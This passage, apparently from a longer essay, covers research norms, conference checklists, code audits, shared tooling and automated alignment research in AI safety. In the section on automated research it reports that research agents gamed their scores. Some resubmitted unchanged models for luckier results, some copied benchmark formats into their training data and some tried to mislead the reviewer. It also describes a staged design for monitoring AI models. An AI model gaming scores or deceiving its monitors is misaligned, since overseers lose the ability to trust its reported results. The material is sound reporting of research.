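People can also be wrong about what others think. In the early 1970s, interviewers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people wrongly believe that their private views are unusual and act in public as though they didn't hold them.

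Bicchieri uses this to explain how a norm can survive when most people dislike it. Each person sees the others comply and assumes they believe in the norm. Silence in a laboratory could work the same way. If five people privately think an experiment needs more containment but none speaks up, each may conclude that the other four are satisfied.

Some evidence of such mistakes comes from natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael and colleagues asked researchers for their own views and for their guesses about colleagues' views. A large majority thought the field should give higher priority to insights from neighbouring fields, but they greatly underestimated how many others agreed. The survey had 327 valid responses, according to *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*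 (2025).

The result is suggestive, but people who like ideas from other fields may also be more willing to answer a survey about them. If so, respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views could be too low for the people surveyed but about right for the whole field. The survey also didn't ask about safety. If researchers similarly underestimate how much their colleagues care about safety, publishing accurate survey results would be a cheap way to help, though it would backfire if the results showed that most didn't care.

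### What conferences have tried

A conference reaches a large share of the people who publish in a field. It can announce a practice, show who follows it, and penalise those who don't. Most of the good evidence on whether this works concerns reproducibility, which means getting the same results from the same data and code. A safety claim is worth little if nobody can repeat the experiment behind it, though reproducible research isn't necessarily safe.

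*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a programme at NeurIPS 2019. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the forms about responsible research that authors had filled in for EMNLP 2025, a leading NLP conference. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) used AI agents to check the code behind papers at STAI-X 2026, a much smaller conference.

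| Intervention | Design | Response | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code policy, NeurIPS 2019 | Organisers expected code with accepted papers but did not require it | 74.4% of final papers linked to code | The share was below 50% a year earlier, but there was no comparison group |
| Reproducibility checklist, NeurIPS 2019 | Authors had to fill in a form | 34% of reviewers found the answers useful | No conclusive evidence of better papers |
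| Responsible research checklist, EMNLP 2025 | Authors answered 23 questions, and organisers published the answers | 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks | The study covered answers, not changes in research |
| Code audit, STAI-X 2026 | Agents checked the code, and unresolved problems kept a paper out of the proceedings | Authors responded to all 20 problems raised | Authors repaired or clarified ten of 36 papers |

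### Why code sharing spread

NeurIPS had the softest kind of policy, and compliance was high. ICML had been stricter earlier that year, telling authors that code availability would count in its decisions, and 67% of its final papers had code. The comparison suggests that a penalty wasn't essential. It doesn't show that soft rules work better than strict ones, because code sharing was already growing and the two conferences had different deadlines and authors.

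The reviewers' answers help explain why. In 3,881 cases, reviewers said they wished a submission had come with code. That is close to what Bicchieri means by an expectation, and authors could feel it because reviewers decide whether a paper gets in. Reviewers reported 5,298 cases in which code was available, but they looked at it in only 2,255 of them and found it useful in 1,315.

The mandatory checklist is harder to assess. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For the other papers, some authors may have ticked the box without providing code, but reviewers may also have missed it. 36% of papers treated error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, as not applicable, even though only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Bicchieri observes that people sometimes evade a norm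 by deciding that it doesn't cover their situation, and a "not applicable" option makes that easy.

Papers whose authors answered yes to more questions were more likely to be accepted. According to Jinnath and Zhao, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson et al., 2023) found the same pattern across 10,405 NLP submissions. It also found that some authors gave the same answer to every question. Careful researchers probably write better papers and can answer yes more often, so the answers themselves may not affect decisions. But an author who hears about the pattern has a reason to answer yes whether or not it is true.

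NeurIPS also invited volunteers, many of them students on university courses, to try to reproduce accepted papers. They signed up for 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted that year, so an author could expect that someone might check their work.

### From impact statements to a checkbox

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to write a statement of their work's broader impact. A year later it replaced the statement with questions on a longer checklist. One question was whether the authors had discussed potential negative societal impacts, and another was whether they had read the ethics guidelines and made sure that the paper conformed to them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), a study of the conference's 2021 reviewing, includes a completed copy of the checklist.

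The change saved time for people whose work had no obvious use, such as a proof about how fast an algorithm converges. It also let authors answer in one word what they previously had to explain. The question about the guidelines can't reveal much, because anyone who answers no is admitting to breaking the rules.

Jinnath and Zhao examined 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP and found that authors reported following reproducibility practices more often than ethical ones. Of the 2,074 explanations that main-track authors gave for answering no to a question that applied to them, 213 were blank and 721 had ten words or fewer, so Jinnath and Zhao judged about 45% inadequate. Some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. About 6% of checklists contained contradictory answers, for example to a general question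 and a more specific one below it.

These numbers probably make authors look somewhat worse than they are. A short answer such as "We release no data" is a good reason for not discussing a data licence. Questions about human participants had especially low compliance, but many NLP papers have no human participants. Some papers may also carry no risk worth discussing, but it's hard to believe that half the papers do in a field whose methods can help with surveillance and propaganda.

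Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, among other changes. That would prevent blank answers, but authors in a hurry could meet it with filler. Requiring authors to name one way someone could misuse their work would at least give reviewers a specific claim to dispute.

Publishing the answers could strengthen or weaken norms. Authors who don't share code learn that they are in the minority when they see that three quarters of papers come with it, but seeing that half of their colleagues dismissed the question about risks shows authors that they can do the same. Bicchieri's definition implies that transparency strengthens a norm only when most people already comply or when readers visibly disapprove of those who don't.

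### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS currently requires papers to include a completed checklist but is lenient about the answers. According to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers and ethics reviewers can see the answers, and reviewers should treat them as one factor in their evaluation. The final version of the checklist appears with the published paper.

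But the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025) add that answering no is generally not grounds for rejection. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, an author who leaves an online profile out of date also risks immediate rejection, so an outdated profile can endanger a paper more than admitting that the paper doesn't discuss potential harms.

Organisers have a good reason to be lenient when authors answer no. If they punished that answer, dishonest authors would answer yes and only honest ones would suffer. Leniency works better when somebody compares the answers with the paper. NeurIPS tried this in 2024 with an AI assistant that gave authors feedback on their checklists before submission. Its prompt, printed in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), instructed the model to accept a no if the author gave a proper reason, such as error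 bars requiring too much computation. But Dong and colleagues report that, in a test, people got better evaluations from the assistant by rewriting their justifications without changing the paper.

Ethics review instead depends on volunteers, who examine papers that raise ethical concerns. NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to take up to five papers for the 2026 conference. At five each, the 641 ethics reviewers of 2025 could have covered 3,205 papers, or about 15% of that year's submissions. That may be enough if few papers need attention and the technical reviewers recognise those that do. Recognising them is the harder part, because technical reviewers have the authors' answers to guide them, and many authors dismiss the question about risks.

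The main review period in 2026 lasted two weeks, the first of which coincided with ICML. ICML had its own volunteer effort that year, Open Reproductions, to repeat published results. According to Dong and colleagues, it led some authors to correct their papers. In one case, however, organisers had to withdraw a claim that a result was wrong, because the people checking it had compared running times in different units.

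### Audits that check the work

Of these interventions, the audit at STAI-X is the closest to a real inspection. For each table and figure, authors first listed the command that produced it, how much the results might vary, and what outsiders couldn't reproduce. AI agents then examined the code and ran it where feasible. Human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors and when each one was resolved.

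Asking authors first turned out to be important. Of 133 checks, 85 failed to reproduce the result, but in 68 of those the auditors requested no further action, often because the authors had already explained the obstacle, such as confidential data or a full run that would take too long. Counting failures alone would have been unfair to many authors. It would also have missed the three successful checks, out of 48, that revealed something needing clarification or repair.

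Dong and colleagues designed the system they evaluated, and some results remained unverified even after reviewers had closed every issue. Thirty-six papers is also few compared with the 5,290 that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. But the audit changed what authors did, and nobody has shown that the checklists do. Its method would also suit safety claims that outsiders can test by running code, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a team had properly contained an agent six months earlier.

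### How the AI safety community formed its own standards

Some groups form norms without a conference to impose them. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the everyday practices of the AI safety community in an ethnography, which Ahmed presented at Stanford in November 2023. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises the presentation, which described a community with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. The community has "its own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims".

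Ahmed identified four activities that hold the community together:

- **Online forums and career advice.** Members record ideas quickly on sites such as LessWrong. Only people whom moderators consider experts can contribute to a sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, which serves as a substitute for a journal.
- **Forecasting.** Predictions about AI give people a reason to work on safety and help with recruitment, especially when progress is faster than forecast.
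- **Research.** Staff at AI companies and at nonprofits funded by effective altruists do much of it, increasingly with academics.
- **Prizes.** Large awards draw in outsiders, though Ahmed considered them less important than the rest.

The threshold model may explain why this worked. When members of a small group read the same forum, they can see what the others do, so a practice needs only a few early adopters to spread. Someone who posts an unfinished idea for criticism, or puts a probability on a prediction, can expect others to do the same.

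The disadvantage is that outsiders never see any of this. Someone who publishes at NeurIPS and doesn't read the forums has no reason to think these practices apply to them. This may help explain why so many researchers in Field's survey had barely heard of instrumental convergence. Members who share an education and an outlook can also miss objections that would be obvious to outsiders. Ahmed found no consensus within the community about how to measure progress, which makes it harder for members to notice shared mistakes.

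At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, used one of the field's own arguments against insularity. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that if a system optimises only some of the things a person cares about, then under mild assumptions the result can become arbitrarily bad for that person. By the same mathematics, if the things left out matter to somebody else, that person ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits.

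Audience members objected that the proof treats the things people care about as independent. The objection is strong here, because a method that stops agents from breaking into computers protects people whether or not anyone consulted them. The proof is more convincing when applied to decisions about which harms to study first, because more attention to one problem often means less for another.

Ahmed's findings describe how the community works but don't measure whether insularity has made its research worse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws on the same ethnography and emphasises how heavily members rely on trust and reputation. This reliance is efficient among people who know one another, but a regulator or a researcher in another field can't tell whose reputation to trust.

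### A written code that is not yet a norm

In July 2026, Navaie proposed an Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment as a remedy. Its eight principles include openness about methods, reporting of failed experiments, claims no stronger than the evidence, and independent attempts to break important results. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label conjectures and track uncertainties, while someone whose results will justify releasing a model has to follow the whole code.

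Researchers may keep dangerous details private only if a committee with an outside member approves the decision and sets a date or condition for reconsidering it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave neither a date nor a condition when they withheld their methods for attacking cryptography.

To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five features:

| Feature | Papers that had it |
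|---|---|
| Discussion of remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Results for worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 |
| Release of materials and methods | 1 |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 |

None of the ten cited a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Navaie calculates that, given the sample size, the true share could still be as high as 27.8%. The formula for this upper limit, when none of *n* papers has a feature, is:

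*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

With *n* = 10 and *z* = 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, it comes to 3.84 / 13.84, or about 0.28. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would contain no such papers about 11% of the time.

The study has weaknesses besides its sample. Navaie coded the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The test is also biased against finding verification, because other teams usually try to replicate a result after it is published, too late for the paper to cite them. Searching for later replications would be fairer. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

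In a separate exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. The published averages for independent verification range from 0 for papers on finding dangerous behaviour to 1 for those on interpretability and robustness, although Navaie says they were near zero in every group. Some averages may be higher because papers could earn partial credit for releasing materials that would help others check the work. The field seems to do too little independent checking, but these two exercises can't establish how much it does.

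The pilot is more informative about existing norms. All four papers on robustness or on testing for dangerous behaviour reported worst cases, and none of the six on RLHF or interpretability did. That looks like a norm within particular specialties, though researchers in them may report worst cases simply because that is what they study. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, which authors can do in a few paragraphs and reviewers routinely expect.

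Navaie's code doesn't meet Bicchieri's conditions. Hardly any researchers can know about it yet, so few can believe that their colleagues follow it or expect them to follow it. Its content also isn't quite settled. The eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" (habits that expose bias and speculation) in the list of duties but "decision relevance" in the scoring guide, so two researchers could both try to follow the code and do different things.

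Navaie recognises most of this and treats adoption as a coordination problem, since a laboratory that is the only one to follow the code bears the costs while others carry on as before. Navaie proposes changing what people can expect from institutions. Conferences could require independent checks for major safety claims, funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets to pay for them, and regulators could add similar requirements to their rules.

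Conferences are probably the best place to start, because nearly everyone in the field wants to publish at them. But if they only added eight more questions to a form, the answers would probably look like those at EMNLP. Navaie anticipates this and proposes checking a random selection of papers and publishing the overall results. If a conference checked one paper in 20, an author who made empty promises in every paper would have a 40% chance of being checked at least once in ten papers. STAI-X has shown that AI agents can do much of the checking, though experts still have to judge what the agents find.

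## How shared tools change the cost of safety work

Following a rule that requires more checking takes extra resources. The alignment tax is the extra money, time or computation that a safer way of working requires, or the performance it sacrifices. Some researchers use the term only for lost performance, as when a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also gets slightly worse at harmless ones. But weeks of extra work may be a bigger deterrent for a team deciding whether to test its agents properly.

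The tax has four parts: the work of building a test, a monitor or an isolated environment; the time researchers need to learn to use it correctly; the processor time that safety work takes up; and whatever the finished system does worse, or more slowly, because of the precaution. Sharing a tool mostly reduces the building work. It does little to reduce lost performance, which depends on the safety method itself.

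### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August 2026, as it extended monitoring to more of its research, that monitors use roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work they check. Inference means running a model, as opposed to changing its weights. A project that spends $1 million on inference would spend about $1.2 million with monitoring. On a fixed budget, the team would have to do about 17% less work, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83. The estimate covers only monitored inference, not weight updates or unmonitored work, and the percentage varies a lot from one workload to another.

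OpenAI keeps the cost down by monitoring in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. The extra cost is roughly:

Overhead = *d* + *p* × *i*

Here *d* is the cost of the detectors, *p* is the share of work they flag for investigation, and *i* is the cost of investigating it, all relative to the cost of the work itself. Suppose, for illustration, that detectors add 2% and an investigation costs as much as the work it examines. Investigating everything would more than double the total cost, but investigating 18% of the work would add only 20%, including the detectors. Detectors that raised half as many alarms would cut this overhead to 11%, provided they still caught the real problems.

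The 20% figure also excludes the work of building the system. OpenAI reports that its new security requirements took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figures. A smaller developer that copied the system would have to repeat much of that engineering.

### When sharing pays

Suppose a system for testing agents takes 400 hours to build and 20 hours to learn, and 50 teams need one. If every team builds its own, they spend:

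50 × 400 = 20,000 hours

If one team builds it and all 50 learn to use it, they spend:

400 + 50 × 20 = 1,400 hours

Sharing saves 93% of the time. Even two teams would gain, spending 440 hours instead of 800.

Maintenance makes the case less one-sided. Models and software libraries change, and a test that nobody updates soon stops working. Suppose a private system needs 40 hours of upkeep a year. The shared one needs 1,000, because its maintainers have to support everybody's models, answer questions and review contributions, and each team also spends 10 hours a year keeping up with the changes. For *n* teams over *t* years, sharing then saves:

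*n*(380 + 30*t*) − (400 + 1,000*t*) hours

| Teams | Hours saved after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19,100 | 21,100 | 23,600 |
| 10 | 2,700 | −100 | −3,600 |
| 3 | −170 | −3,810 | −8,360 |

For 50 teams, sharing is worthwhile for as long as they use the system. For ten, it stops being worthwhile just before the end of the fifth year, and for three, within the first. On these figures, joint upkeep takes fewer resources than separate upkeep only with 34 or more teams. Ten teams would do best to build the system together and then each maintain a private copy, but the copies would become different over time, making the teams' results harder to compare.

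The calculation also holds only if the shared system suits every team. A team that needs more than 380 hours to adapt it would save time by building its own. If the shared system scores answers wrongly, 50 teams publish wrong results instead of one, although 50 teams are also more likely to notice the error.

### Four kinds of shared infrastructure

| Infrastructure | What it mainly saves | What researchers still have to do |
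|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework (Inspect) | Building the software that runs tests | Decide what to test and whether the score means anything |
| Remote access to model internals (NNsight and NDIF) | Buying and running hardware for large models | Design the experiment and interpret the results |
| Automated auditing tool (Petri) | Writing scenarios and reading every conversation | Check the scenarios and the automated judge |
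| Shared computing | Paying for processor time | Apply for it, then build everything else |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built Inspect and in April 2024 released the code for anyone to use. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, specifies how the model should attempt them, perhaps as an agent with tools, and chooses a scoring rule, such as an exact match with a known answer or another model's judgement. Inspect connects to the model, can run the model's tools in an isolated environment, and records each step. Someone else can then run the same test on a different model with little new code.

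A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds ready-made tests. Its maintainers say on their funding page, Manifund's *inspect evals*, that people would otherwise have to rely on unmaintained code from individual research projects. Upkeep takes substantial work. UK AISI released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on May 20 and version 0.3.271 on September 26, an advance of 47 version numbers in 129 days, or about one every three days.

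NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) help with interpretability research, which involves reading and changing a model's internal activity. This is difficult with a large model, even if its weights are public, because the model needs so much memory. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, so it needs six H200 chips just to hold the weights. NDIF, a publicly funded US project, keeps such models running on its own servers. A researcher uses the NNsight software library to write a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change. NNsight sends the program to NDIF, which runs it on the model and returns only the requested values. Many researchers can use the same running copy. They can use NDIF only with the models it hosts, so they can't use it to study the leading companies' private models.

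Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to test another. The researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, for example that the model has made a serious mistake and its manager is asking what happened. An auditor model then plays the manager, makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses, and talks with it for several turns. A third model scores the conversation. This takes much less time than writing scenarios and fake tools by hand, so researchers can try far more situations. But if the third model tends to score conversations incorrectly, the errors will affect many results.

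Shared computing programmes give outsiders processor time. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of one, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. Researchers propose a project, reviewers assess it, and successful applicants get an allocation on a public or company machine. Applying instead of paying suits academics who have more time than money. The allocation doesn't include engineers, data or access to unreleased models.

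The newest tools are meant to reduce the time people spend reading the records of long agent tests. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe in *Transect* an evaluation in which agents doing AI research generated almost 13 million tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take roughly 650 hours. Transect divides the record into phases on a timeline, uses language models to label what the agents were doing, and links each label to the original text. In this test, it revealed that the agents did a lot of routine work and manuscript writing but made little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, which a final score would not have shown.

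In its post announcing the tool, *Transect* (2026), UK AISI warns that the automated labels can be wrong or misleading. Pilditch and colleagues add that evaluators have much freedom in setting up such an analysis, which makes it harder to reproduce. For example, two honest teams could choose different judges and reach different conclusions about the same run.

### Evidence of use and evidence of benefit

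There is good evidence that people use Inspect. METR has built its own platform on top of it and, in a comment that UK AISI published, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its work. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, reports contributions from hundreds of users. The maintainers of Inspect Evals also name UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and METR as users, though they do so in a request for funding.

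The most informative case is an older one, the switch to Inspect by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of test samples with its own framework. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) announced that Apollo would drop that framework and build all new evaluations in Inspect, following a three-month trial. Its reasons included duplicated effort and the trouble of converting tests into whatever format a partner used. Apollo presumably expected to save time, and its decision to abandon working software after a trial is better evidence of this benefit than a download count. But Apollo published no figure for the hours saved, and it couldn't know what it would have found if it had kept its own framework.

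None of this shows that Inspect has led to more or better safety work. Without it, many teams would probably have adopted another free framework, in which case its effect is much smaller than 400 hours per team. Teams may also have spent some of the saved time on work unrelated to safety.

Shared computing would be the easiest of the four to test properly. Most programmes have more applicants than machines, so reviewers could choose by lottery among the proposals they rate about equally. A few years later they could compare the winners with the losers by counting results that other teams had replicated or developers had adopted. The number of papers would be a weaker measure because it would mostly reflect how many experiments each group had the computing to run.

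Tools that save time might also help a practice spread. In the threshold model, a precaution that takes 20 hours instead of 400 probably needs fewer early adopters before the rest join in. Nobody seems to have measured this for a safety tool either.

### What AI agents do cheaply

Tools reduce the labour in a research project, and AI agents can now replace some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of users, invented facts and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

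For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and used no test data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

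Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, going from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares for the *k* benchmarks using a geometric mean, the *k*th root of their product. Three shares of 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.4. Shares of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 have the same ordinary average but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

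The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, the treated models behaved better in almost every comparison. Variety in the benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised for only one did not find methods that generalised.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented faithfully. On all seven faults that the people worked on, the agents beat the best human method, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair in two ways. The people could not see their results and try again, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well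 by luck.

The comparison shows more about cost than about whether agents or humans do better research. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. The agents also needed roughly 75 hours of training time on a single chip, a small amount for a shared computing programme. These figures exclude the cost of the people who designed the system and validated the benchmarks.

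Chen and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed one at a time, a kind of comparison that is missing for Inspect. Without the forum where agents shared results, the gap they closed on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Sharing results seems to help, at least among agents, but each figure comes from a single run, and the two scores for the full system (23.3% and 29.4%) differ by about as much as the forum appeared to add.

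In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The main experiments used Petri as an independent test, but here the agent was optimising the Petri score throughout, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour in general.

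A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Checking for cheating adds to the cost of using agents for research. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so somebody using a more determined agent would need to spend more on checking it.

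### What AI agents still do badly

All of that work had a number to improve. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that such tasks can be given even to untrusted AI systems, because anyone can check the result, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some important questions, such as whether a method will still work on a much more capable model, have no number to improve.

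In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge which safety research is worth doing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, then asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

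Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models at other work, scored near chance. Fable 5 did better (69%) on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, and its successors may improve on that.

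People aren't very consistent judges either. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgements after discussion, and reached 77% only once Baig and colleagues excluded the close calls. The 77% therefore applies to easier decisions, and an expert's opinion on an ordinary one may be worth less than its price suggests.

Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. This is compatible with the results above, because an agent that can test an idea in half an hour can try 150 of them and keep the best without being a good judge of ideas. If each test took a month, the agent would need to choose well, which is the skill TASTE measures. Chen and colleagues expect the more serious faults to appear only in agents that work for days. Experiments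 on those faults would be slower, so judgement would matter more.

Capability research may gain more from cheap labour than safety research does. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. frmsaul says that AI companies are already automating more and more capability tasks with a numerical score to improve, and that safety researchers should build more benchmarks of their own to keep up.

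### Why cheaper tools can make things worse

A tool reduces the alignment tax only if it lowers the share of a project's resources that safety work takes. Suppose safety testing takes 100 hours of a 500-hour project. If a new tool halves the time for both testing and the other work, testing still takes a fifth of the total, and the team builds capable models twice as fast. If the tool halves only the time for the other work, testing rises to a third of the total, and the manager has more reason to cut it.

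Most of the shared infrastructure can serve capabilities work as well as safety work. Inspect runs tests of programming skill as readily as tests of deception, and its users include people who are developing better software for agents. Approved users can train any model on shared computers. Chen and colleagues' system, whose code is public, improves a model's score on any benchmarks a person supplies, so somebody could replace the deception benchmarks with programming ones. Its capability check doesn't prevent this, because it rejects methods that make a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but accepts methods that make the model better at them. The check is reasonable for avoiding lost performance, but it can't detect a capabilities externality.

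Tools can also draw researchers towards whatever the tools measure. A $10,000 study of people costs ten times as much as a $1,000 automated experiment. If a tool cuts the cost of the experiment to $100, the same $10,000 study costs a hundred times as much as the experiment. Researchers with fixed budgets will be tempted to ask the questions they can afford to answer. If a popular benchmark mostly tracks general capability, which is the problem the safetywashing test was meant to expose, a tool that makes the benchmark easier to run also helps spread a misleading measure.

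Published safety research is certainly narrow in its methods. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. They identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. A paper could use several kinds of evidence:

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores computed automatically | 68.5% | 93.8% |
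| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Evidence from systems in actual use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Audit of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Silva and Oduro's main concern is racial harm. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They argue that the field decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They acknowledge that some of the separation between safety and ethics comes from their own definition of safety, which follows companies' frontier safety policies and puts most work on bias in language models under ethics. But they also found that researchers who show how safety methods such as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English present their work as ethics. This is a fair sign that safety researchers are missing something relevant to their own tools.

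The models read only titles and abstracts, so they could miss a small human study inside a paper. Much of the work that companies and institutes publish themselves also doesn't appear at conferences, which is probably part of the reason only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

The 93.8% doesn't show that tools caused the narrowness, because automated metrics are the normal way to measure results in machine learning and dominate the ethics papers too. The share of safety papers that mentioned any harm to people or social groups was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25. If Inspect and similar tools had drawn researchers' attention away from harm to people, we might expect that share to fall. It seems more likely that safety researchers were already working this way and that the tools have made it easier to continue.

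### Why so few researchers study people

Researchers can't use simulated users to find out whether doctors lose their skills after a year of relying on a model, or whether a lonely teenager becomes dependent on one. These questions require studies of real people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why such studies are rare.

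In every discipline, respondents valued research with people more than they practised it, so lack of interest isn't the main reason they don't do more of it. They rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, access to participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Worries about careers and publication averaged about 1, though they strongly affected a few people.

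One researcher interviewed lost a grant and had to abandon a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Two people's figures can't establish a typical ratio, and a neuroscience study is an expensive example, but even a study at a tenth of that price would cost more than 30 computational papers.

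Money doesn't remove every obstacle to research on people. One researcher had to recruit several times because scammers posed as qualified participants. Medical researchers struggled to reach specialists and patients. Fieldwork depends on partnerships, which one interviewee thought might take ten times as long for a smaller study. Companies and non-profits often have no ethics board to approve such research, while academics who have one may lose momentum waiting for its decision.

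Learning the methods also takes effort. Uncertainty about methods scored 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among those who study AI in its social setting. Software libraries will not change attitudes toward such work. Some supervisors discouraged it, and some technical researchers doubted that talking to ten people could prove anything. One woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

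Researchers also had good reasons for caution. Several had seen badly designed trials, or studies that measured a vague idea such as trust without defining it. A model may be out of date before a study of its users is finished.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one interdisciplinary conference, did not pay participants, and interviewed people who were probably more interested in the subject than most. These respondents may overstate how much the field wants this research, but they are more reliable on the obstacles to doing it, since many have tried.

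The tools that made automated experiments cheaper barely reduce these barriers to human studies, but sharing other resources could help. A standing panel of verified participants would spare each team from recruiting its own, and a common ethics board could serve non-profits that have none. One non-profit already works around the problem by funding student fellowships at universities. Requiring a human study in every safety paper would be a mistake, because a test of whether an agent can escape its container doesn't need one. The requirement would also encourage what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a result look more valid than it is.

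## How safety norms hold or weaken under competition

Shared tools make careful work easier, but a company that takes precautions can still fall behind a rival that doesn't. Competition may therefore lead companies to skip a precaution that nearly all their employees support.

### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better for the company.

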